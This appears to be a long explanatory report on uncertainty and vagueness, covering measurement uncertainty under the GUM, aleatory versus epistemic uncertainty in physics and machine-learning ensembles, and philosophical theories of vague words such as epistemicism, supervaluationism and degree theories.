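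Step 1 is a Type A evaluation, which means a statistical analysis of repeated observations. Step 2 is a Type B evaluation, the GUM's term for any other method. According to a GUM passage reprinted in isobudgets' *Type A and Type B Uncertainty*, the labels refer only to how one evaluates a component and imply no difference in the nature of the components. This claim is contentious for someone who wants to keep imprecision and uncertainty apart, because step 1 starts from ten observations that show how the readings vary, while step 2 starts from two limits and no information about the values between them.

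### From limits to a distribution

The GUM's rule applies when a value is practically certain to lie within ±a of some centre and nothing specific is known about where. It then assigns a rectangular distribution, which has the same height everywhere between the limits and is zero outside them. The average squared distance from the centre is

(1/2a) ∫ x² dx, taken from −a to a, which equals a²/3,

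and the square root of this is a/√3, or about 0.58a.

JCGM's Supplement 1 to the GUM (2008) justifies choosing the rectangular distribution by the principle of maximum entropy. When only the range is known, this principle gives the same distribution as the principle of insufficient reason, which Smets distrusted. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) more cautiously calls the rectangular distribution a reasonable default when there is no other information. If values near the centre are more likely, NIST suggests other shapes, such as a triangle, which has a standard uncertainty of a/√6, or about 0.41a.

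Converting the limits to a rectangular distribution adds information that the limits did not contain. A display of 21.3 means only that the thermometer's internal reading was between 21.25 and 21.35. The distribution adds a probability of about 58% that the reading was within 0.029 of 21.3, which does not follow from the display alone.

When a thermometer rounds its reading, it is usually harmless to add the assumption that all temperatures within the rounding interval are about equally likely. The temperature of a bath that varies over many display steps has no tendency to settle at a particular point between two of them. This is a physical reason for the assumption, like the symmetry of a die. A manufacturer's promise that a thermometer is "accurate to ±0.5 °C" gives no such reason, because the maker might adjust every unit to be nearly perfect or ship a whole batch that reads 0.4 °C too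 high.

Metrologists can answer the cube factory puzzle, at least, because measurements usually have narrow limits, and the choice between describing a cube by its side or its volume then hardly matters. The puzzle's answers differed so much because the sides could be anything from 0 to 2 cm. If a cube's side is instead 10 cm give or take 0.05 cm, an even spread over the side gives a probability of 0.5 that the side is at most 10 cm, and an even spread over the volume gives 0.4975.

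### Ten lengths

The conversion matters more when measurements are added together. Suppose a carpenter measures ten boards to the nearest millimetre, so that each length is right to within 0.05 cm, and wants to know their total length.

If each reading is treated as an interval, the limits add. When each of ten boards may be up to 0.05 cm longer or shorter than its reading, their total length is within 0.5 cm of the sum of the readings.

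If we treat the errors as independent and rectangular, the squares of their standard uncertainties add instead. Each board's length has a standard uncertainty of 0.05/√3 = 0.029 cm. The total length of the ten boards has √10 times that, or 0.091 cm, and a coverage factor of 2 makes this ±0.18 cm.

| Number of boards | Adding the intervals | Independent rectangular errors, coverage factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
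| 1 | ±0.05 cm | ±0.06 cm |
| 10 | ±0.5 cm | ±0.18 cm |
| 100 | ±5 cm | ±0.58 cm |

In the first row, the 95% range is wider than the range that is certain to contain the length because it was calculated with a factor of 2. That factor suits a bell-shaped distribution, which sums of many independent errors approach. A single rectangular distribution needs a factor of only about 1.65 for 95%.

With ten boards, the second method is much more informative, because ten large errors in the same direction are unlikely. If the errors are independent and rectangularly distributed, the total error almost never falls in most of the ±0.5 cm interval, and the chance that it exceeds 0.45 cm in either direction is about one in two billion.

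### The case for intervals and the reply

Advocates of interval methods object that the carpenter has only ten ranges, with no information about where each length lies within its range, and that this cannot justify 95% confidence that the total is near the middle. The extra confidence comes from the assumptions rather than from measurement. The encyclopaedia entry *Uncertainty of measurement* accordingly recommends intervals for plus-or-minus ranges when no particular distribution seems justified or the errors may not be completely independent.

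Of these two conditions, independence is the one to check first, because the total can be further off if it fails. Suppose the errors are independent and centred on zero, but not rectangular. In the worst case, every board is off by the full 0.05 cm, with either direction equally likely. Two standard deviations of the total are then 0.32 cm, which is less than twice the stated figure. If instead each error is rectangular but all ten are the same, the total can be off by the full 0.5 cm.

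Metrologists reply that intervals have hidden assumptions too. Few limits are absolute. A carpenter, for example, can misread a ruler by a whole millimetre. Scatter like that of the ten thermometer readings has no natural limits, so anyone who describes it by an interval has to judge which errors are too improbable to include.

The GUM calls for an uncertainty that other people can use directly as a component when they calculate the uncertainty of the next result. It aims for a realistic value rather than a "safe" one, because safe values become very wide over a long chain of calculations, and then good parts fail inspection and real differences go undetected. The GUM does not require errors to be independent, since its formulas include a term for correlation, but somebody has to notice that the errors are related.

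### A shared calibration error

Suppose the carpenter's ruler has a worn end that makes every board seem longer than it is by the same unknown amount. The carpenter knows only that this error is within ±0.05 cm, and rounding is negligible. The limits for each board are the same as before, so someone who sees only "±0.05 cm" ten times will again calculate ±0.18 cm.

This is wrong because a shared error doesn't cancel. It grows tenfold over ten boards, so the total may be off by up to 0.5 cm. Even if the shared error has a rectangular distribution, the ±0.18 cm range contains the true total only about 37% of the time, instead of the stated 95%. Adding the intervals gives ±0.5 cm, which is correct however the errors are related.

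In an example from the GUM, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard resistor, whose standard uncertainty is 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. The uncertainty of the total is 1 ohm. Treating the ten values as independent gives 0.32 ohm, which the GUM describes as incorrect. The GUM's method gives 1 ohm while still using probabilities, so the mistake is assuming independence, not using a distribution.

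Repeating the measurements with the same ruler will not reveal the problem, because every reading contains the same error. An independent check can reveal it. If the ten readings add up to 200.4 cm and a good steel tape shows 200.0 cm for the whole row, the 0.4 cm difference is well outside ±0.18 cm but inside ±0.5 cm.

Even rounding errors can have a common cause. If a machine cut all ten boards to 20.04 cm, the carpenter reads each as 20.0 cm and makes the same rounding error every time. The true total is 200.4 cm, and the reported total of 200.0 cm is off by more than twice the stated uncertainty.

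Adding intervals can also mislead, but only by overstating the error. When the carpenter subtracts two readings from the worn ruler to find how much longer one board is than another, the shared error cancels out. Interval arithmetic that ignores the shared cause still gives ±0.1 cm, a range that contains the true difference but is much wider than necessary.

### Choosing a treatment

A distribution is better when there are many errors with separate causes, none much larger than the rest, and when being wrong about one time in twenty is acceptable. Rounding errors on boards of varied lengths are a good example. Intervals are better when the limits are trustworthy but nothing is known about how the errors are related, or when exceeding the limit even once would be serious, as with a beam that has to fit between two finished walls.

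Many measurements contain both independent and shared errors, and it makes sense to treat them separately. Suppose a carpenter measures ten boards, each with an independent rounding error of up to 0.05 cm, using a ruler that adds a shared error of up to 0.02 cm per board. The GUM's method, with rectangular distributions for both errors and the shared error multiplied by ten, gives a total uncertainty of ±0.29 cm. Adding all the intervals gives ±0.7 cm. The carpenter could instead report ±0.18 cm for rounding, with a coverage factor of 2, and a shared error of at most 0.2 cm.

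The third version is longer but easier to reuse. If a colleague adds ten more boards measured with the same ruler, the rounding part grows only by a factor of √2, to ±0.26 cm, while the limit on the shared error doubles to 0.4 cm. The colleague could not tell how much of a single combined figure to multiply by √2 and how much to double.

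## Asking whether uncertainty lies in the world or in the observer

A thermometer's readings may vary at random or from causes that nobody has recorded, and the difference matters when deciding whether to look for those causes. If a draught is responsible, tracking it will make the next reading easier to predict, but keeping records won't help if nothing determines that reading in advance.

Uncertainty can come from indeterminism, where the present state of the world does not fix the outcome, or from ignorance, where the outcome is fixed but the agent does not know what it is. Suppose someone tosses a coin, catches it and covers it with a hand. The coin now shows either heads or tails, so any uncertainty about the result comes from ignorance, and lifting the hand removes it. It is less obvious whether anything had settled the result before the toss, though most people would give heads a probability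 of 1/2 both then and while the coin is covered.

Specialists call uncertainty due to chance aleatory or aleatoric, from *alea*, Latin for a game of dice. They call uncertainty due to lack of knowledge epistemic, from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. The usual test is whether more information would remove the uncertainty. If so, it is epistemic. Naderian also counts uncertainty as epistemic when the process is deterministic but unpredictable in practice, or when the agent chooses not to follow every detail of a very complex process.

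### A coin of unknown bias

A single toss can involve both kinds. Take again the agent who knows nothing about a coin's bias, its fixed chance p of landing heads, and so spreads probability evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1. Score heads as 1 and tails as 0. The variance of the next toss, which measures how unpredictable it is, then splits into two parts, by a formula that *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) applies to machine learning:

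variance of the next toss = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

Even if the bias p were known, the outcome would still have a variance of p(1 − p), so the average of p(1 − p) is the part of the total variance due to chance. The variance of p is the part due to ignorance of the bias. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of p is 1/2 and the average of p² is 1/3. The part due to chance is therefore 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, the part due to ignorance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the total is 1/4.

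If the agent then sees 8 heads in 10 tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss rises to 0.75 and the total variance falls to 0.1875. About 0.173 of this variance is due to chance and 0.014 to ignorance, and the part due to ignorance is less than a fifth of what it was before the tosses.

| What the agent knows | Probability of heads | Total variance | Chance | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
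| Nothing about the bias | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.1667 | 0.0833 |
| 8 heads in 10 tosses | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.1731 | 0.0144 |
| 800 heads in 1,000 tosses | 0.80 | 0.1604 | 0.1602 | 0.0002 |
| The coin is fair | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0 |
| The coin has two heads or two tails, equally probably | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0 | 0.2500 |

The chance part is an estimate, averaged over the biases the agent still considers possible, so it rose slightly after the first ten tosses even though the coin did not change. The correct figure is 0.16 if the bias is 0.8, and 0.25 if it is 0.5. So an agent who does not know the bias also does not know how much of the uncertainty is due to chance.

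The calculation also assumes that tosses involve chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could arguably predict how it will land. If so, much of the "chance" in the table is also ignorance of the coin's speed and spin.

### What Bell's inequality excludes

Quantum measurements are stronger evidence for indeterminism than coin tosses are. If a physicist prepares an electron with its spin pointing up and then measures the spin along the left-right axis, the result is left or right with probability 1/2 each. In standard quantum theory, "up" is a complete description of the spin, so no further information would improve the prediction. One could still object that electrons might have some hidden property that fixes the result.

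In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test a large class of such theories. In a later version of his argument, two distant laboratories each receive one particle from every pair. One laboratory measures either A₁ or A₂, the other measures either B₁ or B₂, and every result is +1 or −1. Suppose that each pair carries fixed results for all four measurements, and that neither laboratory's choice affects the other's result. Now consider the quantity

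A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂).

If B₁ and B₂ are equal, B₁ − B₂ is 0 and B₁ + B₂ is +2 or −2. If they differ, B₁ − B₂ is +2 or −2 and B₁ + B₂ is 0. The whole quantity is therefore always +2 or −2, and its average over many pairs, S, cannot exceed 2. Each laboratory can measure only one property of each particle, so experimenters choose the settings at random and estimate the four products from different pairs. Quantum theory allows S to reach 2√2, or about 2.83.

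Early experiments found values of S above 2 but left two loopholes. Some laboratories were so close together that a signal could have passed between them, and some detectors missed so many particles that the detected ones might have been unrepresentative. Hensen and colleagues closed both loopholes in a Delft experiment, reported in *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation using electron spins separated by 1.3 kilometres* (2015). They finished each measurement before light could travel from one laboratory to the other, and they counted every trial in which a separate signal had confirmed that the two electrons were entangled. Quantum theory describes entangled electrons only as a pair. In 245 trials, S was 2.42 with a standard uncertainty of 0.20. If a theory of the kind Bell described were true, the probability of a result at least this extreme would be at most 0.039. This is fairly weak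 evidence by itself, but two photon experiments later that year brought the probability below one in a million.

These experiments do not show that the world is indeterministic. Adding chance to one of Bell's theories would not help it, because an average of +2s and −2s is at most 2 however the results come about. The experiments count against theories in which distant choices have no instant effect, whether those theories are deterministic or not. A deterministic theory can survive by rejecting one of the argument's assumptions:

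- In David Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions, which fix the results, but a measurement in one place can instantly affect a particle far away.
- In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of the universe, so a measurement has no single result to explain.
- In superdeterminism, the experimenters' choices of settings are not independent of the particles' hidden properties. Few physicists accept this, since similar reasoning could explain away almost any experiment.

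Bohm's theory also exposes a problem with the usual test for epistemic uncertainty. In this theory something fixes the result, so an observer who cannot predict it is only ignorant. But the theory implies that no observer can learn the particles' positions well enough to improve on the quantum probabilities, so no obtainable information would remove the uncertainty.

### Objective and subjective probability

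People who believe in chance usually think that at least some probabilities are objective. On the frequency theory, the probability of heads is the proportion of heads that a coin would approach in an endless series of tosses. Smets objects that nobody can observe this limit and that the theory does not apply to single events. Propensity theorists such as Karl Popper can assign probabilities to single events because they treat probability as a tendency of the physical set-up. A lopsided coin could have a 0.8 tendency to land heads whatever anyone believes about it and even if nobody ever tosses it.

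The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti denied that objective chances exist. *It's all in your head* (2026), a paper about fine-tuning arguments, quotes his slogan "Probability does not exist". For de Finetti, a probability is an agent's degree of belief in a statement. One can measure it by the price at which the agent would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays €1 if the statement is true.

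De Finetti then had to explain why people talk so successfully about unknown biases, and his representation theorem offers an explanation. Suppose an agent considers a series of tosses exchangeable, meaning that the probability of any sequence depends on how many heads it contains and not on their order. The agent with the even spread, for example, gives head-head-tail, head-tail-head and tail-head-head a probability of 1/12 each. Under the theorem, an agent who would regard any longer series in the same way has beliefs that match those of someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown bias. De Finetti could therefore accept every number in the table without believing in chance. For him, the 1/6 would be the uncertainty that the agent expects to keep however many tosses they see.

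A propensity theorist could reply that agents who start with very different opinions will mostly come to agree that a coin lands heads about 80% of the time, and that the natural explanation is a feature of the coin. De Finetti's theorem shows why exchangeable beliefs converge when agents see the same tosses, but not why about 80% of the tosses keep landing heads. De Finetti could answer that the coin's shape and the way people toss it explain this, without a further property called chance. That answer is reasonable for coins, but harder to give for electrons if standard quantum theory is complete.

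Whether uncertainty lies in the world or in the observer rarely affects what an agent should expect. According to *It's all in your head*, an agent who knows only that the chance of a result is f should believe in that result to degree f.

Smets assumes that exactly one possible world is actual, yet he leaves open whether uncertainty lies in reality. These positions are compatible if each possible world is a whole history that includes the future. An agent can then be unsure which history is actual, whether or not the present already settles the results of future tosses. Leaving the question open seems sensible for someone who only wants to represent what an agent believes.

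### How the split depends on the model

Engineers have a more practical reason to avoid the question. In Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller foresees possibly reducing it with more data or a refined model, and aleatory otherwise. The same uncertainty can therefore change category when somebody builds a better model.

For example, suppose a machine tosses a coin so that heads and tails strictly alternate. An agent who assumes a fixed bias and ignores the order will see 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, and conclude that the coin is fair and that nearly all of the variance of 0.25 is chance. More tosses will strengthen this conclusion, even though someone who looks at the order can predict every toss.

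Information can also move uncertainty from one category to the other without reducing it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example that can be restated with two fair coins tossed in separate rooms. At first, looking at coin 1 would reveal nothing about coin 2. Then the agent learns from a reliable message that both coins landed the same way up. The agent is still 50% confident that coin 2 shows heads, but looking at coin 1 would now reveal how coin 2 landed.

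According to *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026), the line between the two categories depends on when modellers choose to stop improving their model, and nature itself contains no such line. People do apply the labels this way, but that does not make the labels arbitrary. Once an agent has specified which observations it can make and which models it will consider, there is a fact about whether these would improve its predictions. The agent who ignored the order of the tosses was wrong about what a better model could do. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's wording makes such mistakes hard to see, because it classifies uncertainty by what the modeller foresees.

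The dependence on models does not show that all uncertainty is ignorance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that "aleatoric" covers both uncertainty that a particular model cannot reduce, as with the alternating coin, and uncertainty that a fundamental theory treats as irreducible, as with the electron's spin on the standard interpretation.

Engineers still find the labels useful. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li and colleagues use the example of wind loads on a building. The designer treats the wind as random but uses a limited set of records to estimate how often strong winds occur, and more records would improve that estimate. Like Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, Li and colleagues ask analysts to state their assumptions clearly.

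### Measuring the two parts in machine learning

Machine learning researchers adopted the distinction in the 2010s, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a standard introduction. Researchers commonly estimate the two parts by training an ensemble, a group of models that all learn the same task. They take the average uncertainty of the individual models as the aleatory part and the disagreement between the models as the epistemic part.

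Researchers usually measure both parts with entropy instead of variance. For the coin of unknown bias, the total entropy is 1 bit, about 0.72 from chance and 0.28 from ignorance. Ignorance makes up about 28% of the total by entropy but 33% by variance, so the split depends on the measure even in this simple case.

In practice, estimates of aleatory and epistemic uncertainty are often hard to tell apart. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), a review for a machine learning conference, describes a comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues of twelve methods. In every method, the two estimates ranked inputs in nearly the same order, with correlations from 0.8 to 0.999. The aleatory estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at spotting inputs unlike the training data, though epistemic estimates should be better suited to this task because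 they are meant to measure ignorance.

Small ensembles may be part of the problem. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that a finite ensemble cannot produce some combinations of aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five models give an average probability of 0.05 that a scan shows a tumour. If every model were sure, giving either 0 or 1, the average could only be a multiple of 0.2. At least one model must therefore be unsure, so some of the uncertainty has to count as aleatory. With twenty models, the average could be 0.05 even if every model were sure, with one giving 1 and the rest giving 0. Christensen and colleagues find that larger ensembles reduce the problem.

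Designing the two estimates separately may also help. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a system that takes its epistemic estimate from disagreement within an ensemble and learns its aleatory estimate as a measure of how ambiguous the input is. The epistemic estimate tracked the system's errors, while the aleatory estimate tracked disagreement among the people who labelled the data. This is good evidence that the two can be separated, but the aleatory estimate tracked human disagreement only for data that came with records of it.

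Young's main objection would apply even to a perfect estimate. A program might have to predict tosses of two coins, one fair and the other with either two heads or two tails, after training only on tosses of the fair coin. The standard measure classes the program's uncertainty about the other coin as entirely epistemic. More tosses of the fair coin would not reduce that uncertainty, although one toss of the other coin would remove it. The standard measure therefore conflicts with the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove.

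A defender can say that uncertainty is "reducible" if some data would reduce it, even if more of the same data would not. Young accepts that this avoids the contradiction, but points out that reducibility then depends on what data the agent can collect. The amended definition still seems better, because the program's developers would toss the other coin if they followed it, whereas under the original they would collect more of the same kind of data they already have.

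Young also shows that disagreement in an ensemble can be a poor guide to ignorance. Depending on how the models are trained, they may all converge on one answer while the real uncertainty is unchanged, or differ only because they started from different random settings. Jimenez, Juergens and Waegeman's 2026 position paper adds that existing methods largely miss errors from a model that is too simple. An ensemble of models that all ignored the order of the alternating tosses would agree that the coin was fair. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that this kind of error is a mismatch between the models and reality, not a part of their uncertainty. That use of "uncertainty" is defensible, but a developer would still need another way to find the error.

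Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. In the last row of the table, the agent knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails. According to ICLR Blogposts, epistemic uncertainty is maximal here if it means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it depends on how many hypotheses remain. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* argues that many such conflicts are only apparent, because different measures follow from different ways of penalising errors. Disagreement is the more useful measure for an agent deciding whether to toss the coin once more, since one toss would show which hypothesis is true.

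Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think that two terms cannot cover all the quantities researchers want to measure. They propose starting from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is then the loss the agent expects even after choosing the action it thinks is best, and the reducible part is how much the agent expects new data to lower that loss. If the loss is the squared error of a guess, the uncertainty is the variance used for the coin. If the agent has to state probabilities and the loss is logarithmic, the uncertainty is the entropy.

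*JUCAL* (2026) emphasises that the rival definitions all treat aleatory uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the exact probability of each answer given the available inputs. Measuring additional features can reduce it, but that changes the problem. The terms "aleatory" and "epistemic" therefore remain usable as long as everybody knows which inputs are available.

Even so, a measure that suits one purpose can be bad for another. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) tested standard methods on data that several people had labelled, and some methods ranked best on one task and worst on another. They conclude that researchers should state which decision an estimate is meant to support. For example, a program that decides when to pass a scan to a doctor may need to count both kinds of uncertainty, because ambiguous and unfamiliar scans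 can both lead to mistakes. A program that chooses which scans an expert should label next should look for those whose labels would teach it the most, and a scan that experts cannot agree on may teach it very little.

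## Recognising vague words

Vague words have three typical signs: they have borderline cases that no measurement settles, they lack a sharp boundary, and they give rise to the sorites paradox. For example, two doctors can agree on every measurement of a scan and still disagree about whether a tumour is "large". Another scan would not help, because their doubt is about the word. Similarly, John's birth certificate showed that he was 29 but did not settle whether he was in his early years.

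### Borderline cases

Many cases are borderline only for somebody using a particular method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry gives the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can check whether his body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) exceeds 30. If it is close to 30, she can also consider his muscle and bones. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method could settle the question.

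Vague words have absolute borderline cases. The test for such a case is whether someone who knew every relevant fact would still be in doubt. Dorr, in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, compares two questions that most people would not answer with a yes or no: whether there is intelligent life on other planets in our galaxy, and whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". Someone who knew all the facts could answer the first but might still hesitate over the second.

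Using a measurement to settle whether a vague word applies can change the question. A body mass index of 31 shows that a boy is obese only if "obese" means having an index over 30. If his mother meant the word in its everyday sense, she has replaced that meaning with a precise one. This may be sensible, but she should tell anyone who reads her conclusion that she has done so.

Vague words also lack a sharp boundary. Wybraniec-Skardowska (2001), in *Knowledge, Vagueness and Logic*, treats people under 18 as clearly young, people over about 35 as clearly not young, and a 25-year-old as a borderline case. Nobody can name the last birthday on which a person is young. It is equally hard to say at what age the borderline cases begin, so "borderline case of 'young'" seems to have borderline cases too. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and it is a problem for most theories of vagueness.

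### The sorites argument

The sorites takes its name from *soros*, the Greek for "heap". Eubulides of Miletus, who is usually credited with it, asked in the fourth century BC how many grains make a heap. The encyclopedia entry has a version about childhood:

1. A one-day-old human being is a child.
2. For any number n, if a human being is a child when n days old, they are still a child when n + 1 days old.
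3. Therefore, a 36,500-day-old human being is a child.

The first premise is clearly true. The second seems true because one day is too short to end a childhood. The conclusion follows by applying the second premise 36,499 times, but it is false, since a 36,500-day-old is about 100. The argument also works in reverse. If a centenarian is not a child, and being one day younger never makes someone a child, then newborn babies are not children.

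The obvious response is to reject the second premise, but in classical logic this means accepting that for some n, a person is a child when n days old and not a child the next day. "Child" appears to have no such sharp boundary. If it is replaced by a precise term such as "person under 18", the second premise fails on the eighteenth birthday and the puzzle does not arise.

Applying the sorites test to another word requires a series of cases that begins with a clear example, ends with a clear counterexample and moves between them in steps too small to matter. Some vague words fail the test because they don't allow such a series. One can doubt whether cutting one head off a two-headed man counts as decapitating him, but this doubt doesn't come from a series of small steps. "Religion" is vague in several respects at once, and it is unclear how to put all the doubtful movements in a single order.

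The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) entry also advises against defining vagueness by the paradox. If someone finds the flaw in the argument, "child" will no longer generate a paradox but will still be vague, so it is better to treat the paradox as a symptom of vagueness.

### Ambiguity, generality and imprecision

The word "child" is vague, and it is also ambiguous because it can mean either somebody's offspring or a young person. A speaker can resolve the ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended. To remove the vagueness, they have to announce that they are using the word in a special sense, such as "anyone under eighteen", which is not one of its ordinary meanings.

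"Child" is also general, because it covers both girls and boys. Being general doesn't by itself give a word borderline cases. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers, but every whole number is either prime or not. A general word usually makes a statement imprecise, and more facts can make it precise. If a file lists one child for John, a reader can check the birth record to find out whether the child is a girl or a boy.

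In *An information-based discussion of borderline cases in categorization*, Dubois, Esteva and colleagues suggest a quick test for whether a word applies by degrees, which is to put "very" in front of it. "Very young" makes sense, but "very single" does not. Words that pass the test are gradual but not necessarily vague in every sense. Dubois and colleagues distinguish gradualness from vagueness because a word can apply more to one person than to another without anyone being unsure what it means.

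Readers also need to check how an author uses "vague". According to Smets, Zadeh calls "4:00 or 5:00" vague and "about 5:00" fuzzy. But in a 1978 footnote, which Dubois and colleagues quote, Zadeh defines a vague statement as one that is fuzzy and also not specific enough for a particular purpose. By that definition, "4:00 or 5:00" isn't vague, because it isn't fuzzy, and "about 5:00" is vague only for someone who needs a more exact time. In this report's terms, "4:00 or 5:00" is imprecise and "about 5:00" is vague.

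### Epistemicism: a boundary nobody can find

According to epistemicism, vague words have sharp boundaries. One particular day is the last day of childhood, but nobody can know which. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known defender, says in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness* (1996) that statements in vague terms are true or false, but that in borderline cases we cannot know which. On this view, vagueness is a kind of uncertainty because, as with the particles in Bohm's theory, there is an answer but no obtainable information would reveal it.

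The main argument for epistemicism is that it solves the sorites without changing logic. On this view, the second premise is false, and every rule of reasoning that works for precise words also works for vague ones. Crispin Wright, a critic of the theory, sees another merit in it. He says in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (1995) that it shows unsettled meaning to be a theory about how people use vague words, rather than something we observe.

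Williamson explains our ignorance of where a vague word stops applying with a "margin for error". A belief counts as knowledge only if it would not easily have been wrong, so someone can know that a vague word applies to a person only if it also applies to people who are very slightly different. Suppose that "early years" ends after age 29 and that the margin is one year. An agent can know that John is in his early years at 28, because the phrase is also true of people aged 29. Age 29 is a borderline case because the phrase is still true of John, but the agent cannot know this, since it is false of people aged 30.

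Williamson (1997) points out in *Précis of 'Vagueness'* that the same reasoning explains higher-order vagueness. If John is 28, the agent knows that he is in his early years, but it cannot know that it knows this, because it would not have known if he were 29. The agent can therefore be unsure where the clear cases end.

It is hard to see what could put the boundary of "child" on one day rather than the next, since nobody chose it and people's use of the word seems far too rough to select one. Williamson replies that the boundary depends on how all speakers use the word, in a way as hard to predict as the weather months ahead. He adds that a statement is false if nothing makes it true. The philosopher Diana Raffman objects that we could not recognise the right link between use and boundary even if we found it, because we would need to know the boundary to check.

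Another objection is that people who understand the word "old" do not worry that they became old last Tuesday, which suggests that their understanding rules out such a boundary. An epistemicist can reply that somebody who bets against each day in turn being the first day of old age cannot win every bet if they eventually become old, so they should give each day a tiny probability. But this works only if there is a first day, which is the point in dispute. The replies make a hidden boundary coherent, but give little reason to believe in one apart from the advantages of keeping classical logic.

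### Supervaluationism: meaning that nobody has settled

Supervaluationists think speakers have never decided exactly where "tall" begins. In the standard modern version of the view, from Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, a statement is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its vague words precise (a "precisification"), false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither.

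Alxatib and Pelletier's *The Psychology of Vagueness* gives an example with three possible cut-offs for "tall" of 177, 180 and 182 cm. Someone of 185 cm is tall by all three, so "this person is tall" is true. The statement is false of someone of 170 cm, who is tall by none of them, and neither true nor false of someone of 179 cm, who is tall only by the first. "This person is tall or not tall" is still true of the 179 cm person, because it is true whichever cut-off is used.

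An agent makes the same calculation with imprecise information. A host who knows that John's wife is Joan or Ann can be sure of whatever is true in both possible worlds, such as that John is married. Supervaluationists replace possible worlds with ways of drawing the line, which makes vagueness resemble imprecision about language. But one of the two women is John's wife, whereas no cut-off for "tall" is correct. If one were correct but unknown, the theory would become epistemicism.

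Fine's best argument is that vague statements have logical connections even in borderline cases. Suppose a wall is borderline between red and pink. It may be unclear whether the wall is red and whether it is pink, but "the wall is red and pink" is clearly false, because no shade is both. Supervaluationism gives this result, since every acceptable way of drawing the line between red and pink puts each shade on one side only.

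Supervaluationism has an odd consequence in the sorites paradox. Every way of making "childhood" precise puts its end on some day, so the theory counts it as true that there is a last day of childhood. But different ways of making the word precise pick different days, so it is not true of any particular day that it is the last. Critics find it strange that "there is a last day" can be true when no day makes it true. Supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would require a particular day, and they deny there is one. Some add that only language is vague, so we should expect odd results when we apply words to cases that speakers haven't settled. Rosanna Keefe argues that the oddities are worth accepting because the theory as a whole does better than its rivals.

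Higher-order vagueness raises a further problem. If 182 cm is the highest acceptable cut-off, "definitely tall" begins at exactly 182 cm, which is as suspicious as a sharp start for "tall". The usual reply is that "acceptable" is vague too. A cut-off of 160 or 200 cm is clearly unacceptable for a group whose average height is about 180 cm, but some cut-offs are neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable. One then has to explain the vagueness of "acceptable" in the same way, and so on without end. This regress involves no contradiction, but it prevents the theory from ever giving a complete account in precise terms.

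Fine has since moved away from supervaluationism and now treats vagueness as a feature of a range of cases rather than of any single case. On this view, someone who goes through the ages one by one, saying whether each is "thirty-ish", has to stop giving verdicts somewhere, but there is no particular age at which they must stop.

### Degree theories: partial truth

On degree theories, "John is tall" can be partly true. Full truth is 1, full falsehood is 0 and borderline statements fall between them. This is neither uncertainty nor imprecision, because an agent could know John's height to the millimetre and have no doubt about what "tall" means, and the statement would still be only half true. Degree theories therefore treat vagueness as a kind of imperfection of its own. (How to choose the numbers is a separate problem.)

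These theories explain well why the sorites is tempting. Suppose that the truth of "this person is a child" falls steadily from 1 on the tenth birthday to 0 on the twentieth, a span of about 3,650 days. In the logic of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, an "if" statement falls short of full truth only by as much as its second half is less true than its first. Each step of the argument, from one day to the next, therefore has a truth value of at least 1 − 1/3,650, or about 0.9997. People accept each step because it is almost perfectly true, but the small losses add up over thousands of steps.

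The best objection to degrees of truth is the example of a wall whose colour is between red and pink. If "the wall is red" and "the wall is pink" are both true to degree 0.5, the usual rule for "and", which takes the lower of the two values, makes "the wall is red and pink" half true, when it should be false. Łukasiewicz's other rule for "and" adds the two values and subtracts 1, which gives the correct answer of 0. But it also gives 0 for "the wall is red and the wall is red", which should be 0.5. Both sentences combine two values of 0.5, so no rule that uses only those values can get both right.

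Some degree theorists accept that borderline contradictions are half true. Dorothy Edgington instead denies that the values of a sentence's parts determine the value of the whole, which lets her keep classical logic. Her approach is better for reasoning with connected words such as "red" and "pink", but it loses the simple calculations that attract many engineers to degrees of truth.

Degrees also look much too exact. They replace one sharp line between tall and not tall with infinitely many, including one between people who are tall to degree 1 and people who fall just short of it. Dubois and colleagues reply that the numbers are only a convenient way to represent an order, such as one person being taller than another, and that they depend on context. This is a good reply for practical purposes, but it doesn't explain where complete tallness begins, so higher-order vagueness remains a problem.

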